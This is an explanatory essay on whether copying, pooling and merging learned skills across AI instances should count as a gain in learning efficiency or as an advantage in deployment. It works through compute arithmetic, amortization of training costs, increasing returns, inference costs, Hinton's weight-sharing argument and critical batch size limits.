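# Copying, merging and sharing learned skills across AI instances: learning efficiency or deployment advantage?

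## The question, and the estimates in which it arises

A person takes years to learn accountancy, and a colleague who wants the same skill has to study for about as long. But what an AI model learns in training is stored in a computer file, so anyone who has the file can copy it. The copy does accountancy exactly as well as the original, without any training of its own.

The numbers in that file are the model's weights, the values inside a neural network that training adjusts and that hold what the network has learned. To use a model, a company loads the weights onto chips and runs them. Each running copy is an instance with its own inputs and working context, and thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once. The simplest way to pass on a skill is to copy the weights. Developers can also pool the updates or experience of many instances into one shared set of weights, merge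 separately trained models by combining their weights, or distil a skill by training one model to imitate another's outputs.

People who forecast AI progress have to decide how to count the learning saved by copying, merging and sharing skills. Some of them have tried to estimate how much better AI software could still become, partly by comparing AI training with human learning. If copying and merging count as a way of learning more efficiently than a brain, they belong in that estimate and might raise it. If they are an advantage in running many workers after the learning is over, they belong elsewhere in the forecast.

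### Computation, data and two kinds of efficiency

Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. The totals have more than twenty digits, so people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten, and write 1e24 for a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

Training compute is the computation used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the computation used to run the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic model of automated AI research, treats them separately because more training compute tends to yield a more capable model, while inference compute limits how much work the finished model can do.

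Training efficiency is how much capability a training run yields for a given amount of training compute. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience. The two can move in opposite directions. A small network that reads an enormous amount of text can match a large network that reads much less, while using fewer total FLOP. The small network has better training efficiency but worse sample efficiency. People seem very sample-efficient, though the size of their lead depends on what counts as data. One participant in the forum discussion *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* distinguishes all the data that reaches a brain from the part the brain processes for learning.

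### A human lifetime as the yardstick

Early forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when computers would match the brain's raw processing power. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, sets out the standard objection that hardware able to run a brain-like system is no use without the software, and that machine learning produces software through training, which takes far more computation than a single use of the result. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games. It is therefore more informative to compare the computation in a training run with the computation a brain performs between birth and expertise. The brain's learning procedure, whatever it is, can produce a competent accountant or AI researcher with that much computation, so an AI that needs 10,000 times as much has room to improve.

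A brain performs something like 1e15 FLOP/s, and thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so a brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in thirty years. Ajeya Cotra used this figure as the "lifetime anchor" in her draft report on AI timelines, but gave it only 5% of the weight in her forecast, according to the essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*.

The 1e15 figure is uncertain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, including modelling the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from artificial systems that already do what some part of the brain does. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He found anything from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. His figure is a guess at what would be enough, not a measurement of what neurons do,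 and a more efficient program might need less.

The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which arguably gives humans a large head start. A participant in the same discussion of human training data replies that evolution is closer to a search over network designs, settings and reward functions than to training. In support of this, the human genome holds at most about 1e9 bits and an adult brain has perhaps 1e14 synapses, so the genome cannot specify what the synapses come to store. The search took resources that the lifetime figure omits, but the FLOP count of an AI training run also omits the research that found the algorithm.

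### Four OOMs to the brain, and more beyond it

Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the estimate with the fullest breakdown, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* A software intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their simulation starts at the arrival of ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which is AI that can do all the work of AI software research. As an illustration, they picture a company with 30 AI systems in place of each human researcher, each system as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast. They then ask how much headroom there is, meaning how far the software could improve before it reaches "effective limits".

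The first part of the estimate compares ASARA with the human brain. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company trains ASARA with 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what the research organisation Epoch AI thought the biggest developer could manage by the end of the decade. They also assume that ASARA does as much research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. ASARA's training then takes 1e28 FLOP and the human's 1e24, a gap of 4 OOMs. They call this "a very toy calculation" and widen the gap to between 2 and 6 OOMs to allow for uncertainty in both numbers. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP over a lifetime of a billion seconds, which is 2 to 6 OOMs below 1e28. Uncertainty about the brain therefore accounts for the whole range, and any uncertainty about ASARA's training run would widen it further.

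The second part of the estimate covers the gap between the human brain and the limits of learning efficiency. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is over a human lifetime, and give a range for each.

| Source of gain beyond the brain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Brain sees too little data for its size | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| Little of that data bears on the job | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
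| Data could be of higher quality | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Brain algorithms must obey physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Variation between humans shows room for improvement | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Fundamental improvements in the learning algorithm | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| All seven multiplied | about 7,000 to 9e13 | about 4–14 |

The top row matters most. It is based on the "Chinchilla" scaling result, a 2022 finding by DeepMind that for a fixed training budget a language model does best with about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. A brain with 1e14 synapses that takes in one data point a second for thirty years gets 1e9 data points, or one for every 100,000 synapses. If the Chinchilla rule held for brains, a smaller network trained on far more data could match a brain with 4 to 5 OOMs less training compute. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the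 brain may follow quite different rules, which is why the low end of their range is 10. This approach would improve only training efficiency, and would make sample efficiency much worse, because it uses more data to save computation.

The arguments for the other rows are shorter. A human expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant study, and much of what they learn over a lifetime is about other subjects, such as poetry and history. People learn much faster from material that good teachers have organised well, and AI could curate even better material. For variation between humans, a rough calculation in a footnote equates doubling lifetime computation with about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would be equivalent to about ten times the computation.

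Multiplying the ranges together puts the effective limits 4 to 14 OOMs beyond the brain. Davidson and Houlden found the top of this range "extremely high" and suspected that some gains were counted more than once, so they cut it to 10. They don't say which rows the four OOMs should come from. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs below the brain gives a total headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs.

These OOMs measure what they call upward improvement, which means getting more capability from the same training compute. They expect much less room to get the same capability from less compute, because that soon runs into hard limits. There is little historical evidence for gains of this size. Epoch found that the training efficiency for GPT-2, an early language model, rose by 2 OOMs in three years, and it has no examples of much bigger gains over any period.

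*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, February 2025), an earlier note from the same organisation, gave a similar estimate. It assumed 1e29 FLOP for a then hypothetical GPT-6, which put it 5 OOMs behind human lifetime learning. It then added 4 to 12 OOMs for progress beyond the brain, a range taken from Davidson's work in progress, for a total of 9 to 17 OOMs and a midpoint of 13. The midpoint in August was 11. Much of the difference comes from the choice of training run and from where the upper end of the range was cut off, and none of it comes from new evidence about learning.

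### What the headroom does in the forecast

Davidson and Houlden convert OOMs into years using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute by a little over one OOM a year, so 6 to 16 OOMs of headroom equal roughly 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

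Growth models of this kind need some such ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that their curves can reach infinity at a finite date. He doubts anyone in the field expects this to happen, and gives an upper limit on capability as one reason the real process would level off sooner. Davidson and Houlden model the ceiling with a parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates while *r* is above 1 and slows once it is below. They start *r* at a median of 1.2 and subtract a constant amount with every doubling of software, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit.

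At the median, *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, because 1.2 × (1 − 1/6) = 1. If the limit is 11 OOMs away, acceleration ends after a little under 2 OOMs, and an extra OOM of headroom postpones the end by only a sixth of an OOM. If *r* starts at 3.6, the top of their range, the same extra OOM postpones it by 0.72 OOMs. Headroom therefore matters most in the dramatic scenarios, where *r* starts high. Davidson and Houlden put the probability of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%.

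### Where copying would go in the list

The table has no row for copying, pooling or merging, and the closest is coordination. Humans have to coordinate through language, which is slow and imprecise, whereas copies of an AI could exchange the numbers that pass through their networks as they work. Davidson and Houlden guess that this would make large teams 3 to 10 times better, which is 0.5 to 1 of the 6 to 16 OOMs. This row covers more effective communication between colleagues, but not cases where one instance learns a skill and another then has it without learning it.

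In the row on physical constraints, Davidson and Houlden write that the brain "cannot do weight sharing". They mean reusing the same weights in different parts of one network, not sharing weights between copies of a model. For example, a transformer (the design behind today's language models) applies the same weights at every position in a text. A brain would have to learn and store those connections separately in each place. Weight sharing in this sense would be just as useful to a model that existed in only one copy.

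The top row is harder to rule out. Davidson and Houlden suggest that brains see too little data partly because no organism lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. A thousand AI instances could gather a thousand years of experience in one year, if somebody found a way to pool it. Pooling might then be one way to achieve a gain the table already includes, in which case a separate row would count that gain twice.

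The forecast does include copies elsewhere, as parallel labour, with 30 fast systems replacing each researcher. Ord thinks a model that equates AI progress with greater computational efficiency describes a "labour explosion" but not the growth of intelligence itself.

### How much the numbers can bear

Davidson and Houlden say that the part of their estimate for gains beyond the brain involves "a fair amount of guesswork". In the comments under the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson says he interviewed various people about ways in which learning could outdo the brain, asked how big they guessed the gains would be, and had others review the results. One commenter asked why the row on fundamental improvements gives 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, and wrote that known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The commenter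 said the same of the upper estimate of 300 times in the data-quality row.

The objection is a good one. The physical limit usually cited here, Landauer's, is a minimum energy for erasing a bit. It limits the number of operations per joule, but not the number needed to learn a skill such as accountancy. Davidson largely conceded the point. He described that row as the "all other possible improvements" part of the estimate, called it especially ungrounded, and said he had probably understated the uncertainty about the limits. He still defended the exercise, arguing that the distance is very uncertain and that a model should pass that uncertainty on to its results.

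Tadepalli finds that published estimates of even the past rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and the half to one OOM for coordination is a guess about progress that hasn't happened yet. So the lack of a row for copying proves little by itself, because the people Davidson asked may have thought it belonged elsewhere, or may not have thought of it.

A comment under *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* poses a thought experiment. Ten copies of a model spend an hour in parallel, each learning about a different thing, such as trucks, baking or sandcastles. Can anyone then combine what they learned into a single model that is no worse than if it had learned all ten in series? The essay had assumed, as a worst case, that a learning algorithm like the brain's would not allow this. Even if it does, ten copies running for an hour use about as much computation as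 one copy running for ten hours, and they take in as much experience. Has the model then learned more efficiently, or has it used the same computation and experience spread across more copies?

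## Exact copying: spreading one training run over many instances

The ten copies are hard to combine because each learned something different. The company can avoid this difficulty by having one model do all the learning before copying it. Every copy then starts with knowledge of trucks, baking and sandcastles.

The company copies only the weights, which costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Each instance still needs chips and electricity while it runs. Erdil and Besiroglu, writing about the economics of copying for Epoch AI in March 2025, note that companies commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), while a running instance needs a few dozen.

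Copying the weights also leaves out the information in an instance's context. If one instance has read a client's accounts, a second instance with the same weights has no information about the client until somebody gives it the same documents. So a copy has general accounting skills but no information about a particular company's practices, unless training has put that into the weights.

### The cost per instance

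Suppose training takes T FLOP and the company runs N instances. If it divides the training compute equally among them, each instance costs

T/N + R

where R is the compute that the instance uses while running. Spreading a one-off cost in this way is amortization. The table uses the 1e28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for ASARA's training, and 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime.

| Copies (N) | Training compute per copy (T/N) | Multiple of a human lifetime |
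|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e28 FLOP | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1e26 FLOP | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1e24 FLOP | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1e22 FLOP | 0.01 |

With 10,000 copies, the training compute per worker equals what a human uses to learn, and with a million copies it is a hundredth of that. The training run still takes 1e28 FLOP however many copies are made, which is as much as 10,000 people use when they study separately. A company that wants only one artificial accountant has to pay for the whole run.

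The break-even number is T divided by the human figure, so uncertainty in either makes it uncertain. If T were 1e29 FLOP, as Davidson and colleagues assumed for GPT-6, the break-even number would rise to 100,000 copies. If T stays at 1e28, the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between ASARA and the brain puts it between 100 and a million.

Each copy also takes compute to run, which limits how much copying can save. If ASARA matches an expert's brain per FLOP, a copy working at human speed uses about 1e15 FLOP/s, or 3e22 FLOP in a year. With more than about 300,000 copies, each copy's share of the training compute is smaller than the compute for its first year of running, so adding copies saves little more per copy. Human brains also compute while working, so R doesn't favour either side as long as the AI gets as much work out of each FLOP.

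The comparison assumes that each copy does as much work as one human and that there is useful work for every copy. If a copy does half as much, the break-even number doubles to 20,000. A firm that needs fifty accountants has no use for ten thousand, and in research the returns diminish as more people or AIs work in parallel.

There also have to be enough chips. A company that performs 1e28 FLOP in about four months, or 1e7 seconds, has chips that deliver 1e21 FLOP/s. The same chips could run a million copies at 1e15 FLOP/s each. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a roughly similar estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips that trained a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. The million-copy figure also agrees with one scenario from Forethought, which starts with 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed, equivalent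 to about 900,000 researchers at human speed.

The chips won't necessarily be available, because the company may want them for training its next model, and customers compete for the rest. Emberson and Sevilla estimated for Epoch AI in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

### Why a copied skill is unlike a human one

Copying is possible with goods that economists call non-rival, which any number of people can use at once. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on this difference. His example of a non-rival good is a design for a new product, which any number of factories can follow at the same time.

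Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add, which is rival because it is tied to a human body. A person who can add can't be in two places at once or solve many problems at the same time. A drafter or a photocopier can replicate a design for a trivial fraction of what it cost to create, but "training the second person to add is as costly as training the first." Unlike a design, a human skill also disappears when its owner dies.

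In a later essay, *Human Capital and Knowledge*, Romer describes how people get around this. A carpenter who knows how to make a right angle stores that knowledge in the connections in his brain. He can write it down, and anyone can copy the book, but each reader then has to turn the text back into connections in their own brain. Both steps take a lot of effort. Early attempts to build expert systems, programs meant to capture a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, showed how hard it could be to write knowledge down, and education exists because learning from text is hard too.

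Once the ability to add is in a model's weights, it is non-rival, because nobody has to write or study a textbook to pass it on. The chips are still rival, since a GPU doing one client's accounts can't do another's at the same time. In the cost formula, T covers the non-rival part and R covers the rival part, so only T is divided by N.

Romer distinguishes rivalry from excludability, which is the owner's ability to prevent others from using a good. Software is non-rival, but law or encryption can make it excludable. A company can likewise exclude others from using model weights by keeping them on its own servers, so the saving from copying them goes to the company and the people it chooses to serve.

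Non-rival goods also lead to increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles the output. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. The firm can reuse the design, so a second factory with another 100 workers would double the output. Suppose 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. If the firm doubled the engineering as well as the factories and workers, it would make twice as many drives, each with 1.5 times the capacity, and so produce three times as much storage.

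### Doubling the compute, quadrupling the output

Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to AI, with training compute in place of design work and inference compute in place of factories. They write the output, such as lines of code of a given quality, as f(T, I), where T is training compute and I is the total inference compute across all instances. They make two assumptions about f.

The first is that output is proportional to inference compute. Twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference for a model with training T.

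The second is that developers can trade training compute against inference compute. If training compute falls by a factor of x, output stays the same if inference compute rises by a factor of x^c. In symbols, f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c). The exponent c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute needed to replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, which is a factor of four if c is 1.

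They give the example of a developer that spends 1e26 FLOP on training and 1e26 on inference. If it doubles only inference, it can run twice as many copies and get twice the output. If it doubles only training, the better model produces twice the output with the original amount of inference. If it doubles both, its total compute doubles to 4e26 FLOP and its output quadruples. Copying alone accounts for a factor of two, and the rest comes from the better model that every copy shares.

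They also consider an economy in which AIs make computer chips and all the new chips are used to train and run AIs. Each time the stock of chips and the training compute double, the growth rate of the chip stock is multiplied by 2^c, so growth accelerates. They call this a toy model with many unrealistic assumptions, including that chips never wear out. In a software intelligence explosion, better software would have to replace the extra chips.

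### How good is the estimate of c?

The value of c near 1 comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which surveys methods for trading training compute against inference compute. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that it needs less compute to run, or ask a weaker model the same question many times and keep the best answer. The paper's rule of thumb is that each method saves about one OOM of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one OOM of the other.

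The tradeoff between training and inference compute varies considerably by method, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Training a smaller model for longer takes up to 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more training compute and saves up to 0.7 OOMs of inference compute. Repeated attempts can replace 3 OOMs of training with 6 OOMs of inference when answers are easy to check. These ratios imply an average c of about 0.6 in the first case and 2 in the second, so doubling all compute would multiply output by about three or eight, respectively. Any value of c above zero gives increasing returns.

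Newer evidence is close to the original estimate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To reach the same score, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 OOMs, but the ratio is about 14, which is closer to 1.2 OOMs. The difference in FLOP is probably smaller than the difference in tokens, because models with more training are usually larger and use more compute per token. A c of about 1 is a fair reading, but it comes from one benchmark.

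The trade-off also affects how much a company should spend on training. If c is 1, the cheapest way to reach a given level of output is to spend equally on training and inference. Epoch AI found that the two were roughly equal in practice when OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Language models were then trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, so training and inference used similar amounts of compute.

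In the cost formula, equal spending means T equals N × R, so T/N equals R. The table above held T fixed while N grew, but a company that expects to run a hundred times as many copies has good reason to train a better model. It would then spend part of the saving from copying on extra capability, and each copy's share of the training cost would fall by less than a hundredfold. This also helps explain why companies will pay for training runs that would be too expensive to justify for a single worker.

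Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their formula can't hold everywhere. Even when developers combine several methods, the trade-off usually spans only a few orders of magnitude. A model with almost no training won't become a good accountant however long it runs. Their argument still holds because T and I can grow together, so the trade-off only needs to hold while the ratio between them stays within certain bounds.

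Even then, returns can't keep increasing forever. Each product needs some minimum amount of computation, and no model can produce an original token with less than about 1 FLOP. If returns kept increasing, the computation per token would eventually fall below that minimum. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect increasing returns to last for some unspecified number of doublings, until more training no longer improves performance at the task. They also leave out price changes, although a large supply of artificial accountants would lower the value of an hour of accountancy.

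### The cost that copies cannot share

The other limit concerns R. Since late 2024 companies have improved their models partly by having them reason at length before answering, which takes more inference compute on every task. Suppose a new model gets its skill by using 100 times as much inference compute per task. Ord points out that the company's chips can then handle only 1% as many tasks as with an equally capable model that got its skill from training. In the worked example, the company could run only 10,000 copies instead of a million. Each copy's share of the training would go back up from 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP, and running it for a year would take 3e24 FLOP instead of 3e22.

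In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that progress has been moving in this direction. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, is the main method for teaching models to reason at length. Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In one of Ord's examples, this training added about 1% to the cost of producing the model and allowed it to reason for about 30 times as long. Most of the improvement came from the longer reasoning, which has to be paid for on every task, no matter how many copies share the weights.

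In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that a cost that recurs with every use can't be amortized, but predicts that it will fall quickly. Once one model has a capability, developers can train smaller models to match it. They also find ways to run models more cheaply and to get the same answer with less reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in those eight months.

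The reply estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The author warns that small models made by imitating larger ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured trend may make them look better than they are. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running one collection of tests fell much faster, by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 in another calculation that left out an outlying group. Costs are falling fast, but these estimates are too far apart to state the rate with confidence.

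A similar dispute concerns the most capable systems. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled human. This length has grown exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objects that this trend leaves out cost, and thinks there is moderate evidence that the hourly cost at the frontier is rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to the opposite conclusion. It compared AI and human costs at the task length where each successive frontier model succeeds half the time, and found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not increased. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, task length doubled about every three months.

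The Redwood result is more relevant to amortization because it compares the cost of an AI with the cost of a human. An AI that costs more per hour than its predecessor may still be cheap if it does work that would take a person much longer. But Ord's arithmetic about chips is right whatever the trend turns out to be. The number of copies a company can run on the first day depends on the running cost that day, and a drop in cost over the next two years comes too late if most of the forecast progress happens within one year. In such a year, the software that makes models cheaper to run would presumably improve faster too.

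### The same gaps in every copy

If a model has misunderstood a tax rule, ten thousand copies of it will all misapply the rule, and asking one copy to check another's work may not help. Accountants who trained separately will misunderstand different things, so a colleague can often catch the mistake.

The copies can behave differently. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and each instance has a different context, so one copy may succeed where another fails. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Somebody still has to recognise the right answer, so repeated attempts can replace far more training when answers are easy to check, as they often are in mathematics and code. When checking is hard, Villalobos and Atkinson found that repeated attempts could replace only about a tenfold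 increase in training.

More copies make no difference if each attempt has zero chance of success. Ord notes that current ways of using more inference often reach a plateau, beyond which no amount of extra compute helps. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among the models of every release period since reasoning models appeared, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given amount of inference. Epoch AI observes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference. This evidence is about single models running for longer, so it is of little use for estimating how often copies make the same mistake on tasks they can usually do.

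Correcting a mistake that all the instances share takes less work than correcting the mistakes of ten thousand people. The company can retrain the model on the tax rule and replace the file everywhere, so the work of correction is spread over all N instances, as the original training was. But the company has to find out about the mistake first. If a client points it out to one instance, the correction is only in that instance's context, and the other 9,999 keep misapplying the rule.

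## Pooling updates: many instances learning into one set of weights

The company could correct the other 9,999 copies by turning what the one instance has seen into a change to the weights and applying it to every copy. If all 10,000 instances contribute changes, every copy can end up with what any of them learned. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this gives digital systems a huge advantage over brains.

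### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but allow the same model to run on many different machines. He calls such a model immortal because its knowledge survives when a machine breaks. A brain uses much less power, but its knowledge depends on the quirks of its own hardware and dies with it. A younger brain can acquire that knowledge only by learning to imitate what the older one does, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process."

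Thousands of identical digital agents can each look at a different dataset and then average their weight changes, which gives every agent the benefit of all the data. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. *Hinton living with alien beings*, a set of notes on a talk he gave at Queen's University, records an analogy in which a thousand students each take a different course and, after a few years, all know the content of all thousand courses. The agents have to keep sharing their weight changes throughout training, because models that have trained apart for a long time are harder to average.

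Hinton also compares how much information each kind of learner can pass on. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a transcript of an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, he says that copies with a trillion connections share something like a trillion bits in an exchange. A sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to the Queen's notes, so one exchange carries about as many bits as ten billion sentences. A person saying one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say that many. At Queen's, Hinton said that digital copies share information billions of times more efficiently than people do. In the abstract of his June 2025 talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the figure is millions.

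### One pooled update

Suppose three instances have identical weights, and one of those weights is 0.500. The first instance gets a sentence about trucks, the second one about baking, and the third one about sandcastles. Each instance predicts the next word at every point in its sentence, and the training program compares the predictions with the actual words. The size of the error is called the loss.

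The program then works backwards through the network to calculate how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. Suppose the changes to our weight calculated from the three gradients are +0.004, −0.001 and +0.003. The machines exchange these numbers and average them, which gives +0.002. Every instance sets the weight to 0.502 and updates its other weights the same way, so the three are identical again and ready for the next three sentences.

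The update is a compromise, because the weight went up even though the baking sentence alone would have lowered it. A single instance would have made exactly the same update if it had processed all three sentences as one batch (the set of examples used for one update).

Developers already train large models this way, using data parallelism, which splits each batch across many chips and combines the gradients. The training run's FLOP count includes the work of every copy, so pooling doesn't reduce it.

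### Why counting bits does not measure learning

A gradient has one number for every weight, so an instance that reads a page of random letters sends as many numbers as one that reads a good textbook. If a thousand instances read the same page, they all send the same gradient, and the average is no more useful than a single copy.

Suppose a page has 50 sentences, or about 5,000 bits by Hinton's measure. The other instances have the same weights, so they could compute the same update themselves if they received the page. The trillion-bit update therefore contains no information about the world beyond the page's 5,000 bits. Sharing it saves the other instances the computation of reading the page.

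People can't save that effort by copying changes from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same connections. Hinton is right that this makes teaching slow, but his comparison is about how hard it is to pass a lesson on, and a lesson that is easy to pass on may still contain very little.

### The critical batch size

Each example gives only a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, but with diminishing returns. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) works out the batch size beyond which adding examples helps little. Doubling a small batch nearly doubles the progress from each update, because the gradient is mostly noise. Once batches are so large that any two random ones give almost the same gradient, doubling the batch doubles the computation for almost no gain.

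They estimate the improvement in loss from one update as

ΔL = ΔLmax / (1 + Bnoise/B)

where B is the number of examples in the batch and ΔLmax is the improvement from a gradient with no noise at all. Bnoise is the noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the squared size of the true gradient. When B equals Bnoise, each update makes half the maximum progress.

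Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples, E, needed to reach a given level of performance:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

Smin is the smallest number of updates that could be enough, however many examples go into each. Emin is the smallest number of examples that could be enough, however many updates they are spread over. The critical batch size, Bcrit, is Emin/Smin. Since E equals B × S when the batch size is constant, the trade-off can be rearranged as

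S = Smin(1 + Bcrit/B)

E = Emin(1 + B/Bcrit)

Suppose a skill needs at least 1,000 updates and at least a million lessons, so Bcrit is 1,000. Each copy contributes one lesson to each update, and a lesson takes an hour.

| Copies | Batch size | Updates | Lessons | Calendar time | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Bcrit/10 | 11 Smin = 11,000 | 1.1 Emin = 1.1 million | 458 days | about 126 years |
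| 1,000 | Bcrit | 2 Smin = 2,000 | 2 Emin = 2 million | 83 days | about 228 years |
| 10,000 | 10 Bcrit | 1.1 Smin = 1,100 | 11 Emin = 11 million | 46 days | about 1,255 years |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 makes the learning 5.5 times as fast and uses 82% more lessons. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it only 1.8 times as fast and uses 5.5 times as many lessons. A single copy would take 114 years but need the fewest lessons, just over a million. So pooling saves calendar time but never reduces the total experience needed.

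The time saved is also limited, because the updates have to happen one after another. However many copies there are, the 1,000 updates take at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. The minimum is much longer for skills with slow feedback. If the copies only find out a month later whether a set of accounts was right, and can't learn anything useful sooner, 1,000 updates take at least 83 years.

### Measurements of the limit

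McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions". It treats each update in isolation, for example, and assumes that the step size is always the best one. Even so, the trade-off curve fitted most of their training runs well, on tasks that included classifying images, modelling language and playing Atari games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that learned to reproduce pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations for the team version of the video game Dota 2. (They couldn't afford to measure the Dota figure directly, so they used the batch size of OpenAI's Dota team as a lower bound.)

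"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" predicted that harder tasks would have larger critical batch sizes because their examples have less in common. That would help anyone training thousands of copies on a complicated job. But a large critical batch size doesn't mean that learning is efficient. Bcrit is the minimum number of examples needed (Emin) divided by the minimum number of updates (Smin), so it is high when a task needs many examples for each useful update. Dota training can use millions of observations per update because a single observation is a poor guide to playing better.

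The 2018 method estimates the critical batch size from the noise scale, which is unreliable for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size more directly, using two open OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From various points in each model's training, they trained several branches with different batch sizes for 2 billion more tokens, then looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude.

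Because the limit rises during training, Merrill and colleagues started with a small batch and doubled it twice. The 1-billion-parameter model then needed 43% fewer updates than with a constant small batch, and its loss was slightly lower (2.543 against 2.549). With the largest batch from the start, it needed 75% fewer updates and finished with a loss of 2.551. The differences in loss are tiny. All three runs used the same number of tokens, so the gain from larger batches was that fewer updates had to happen in sequence.

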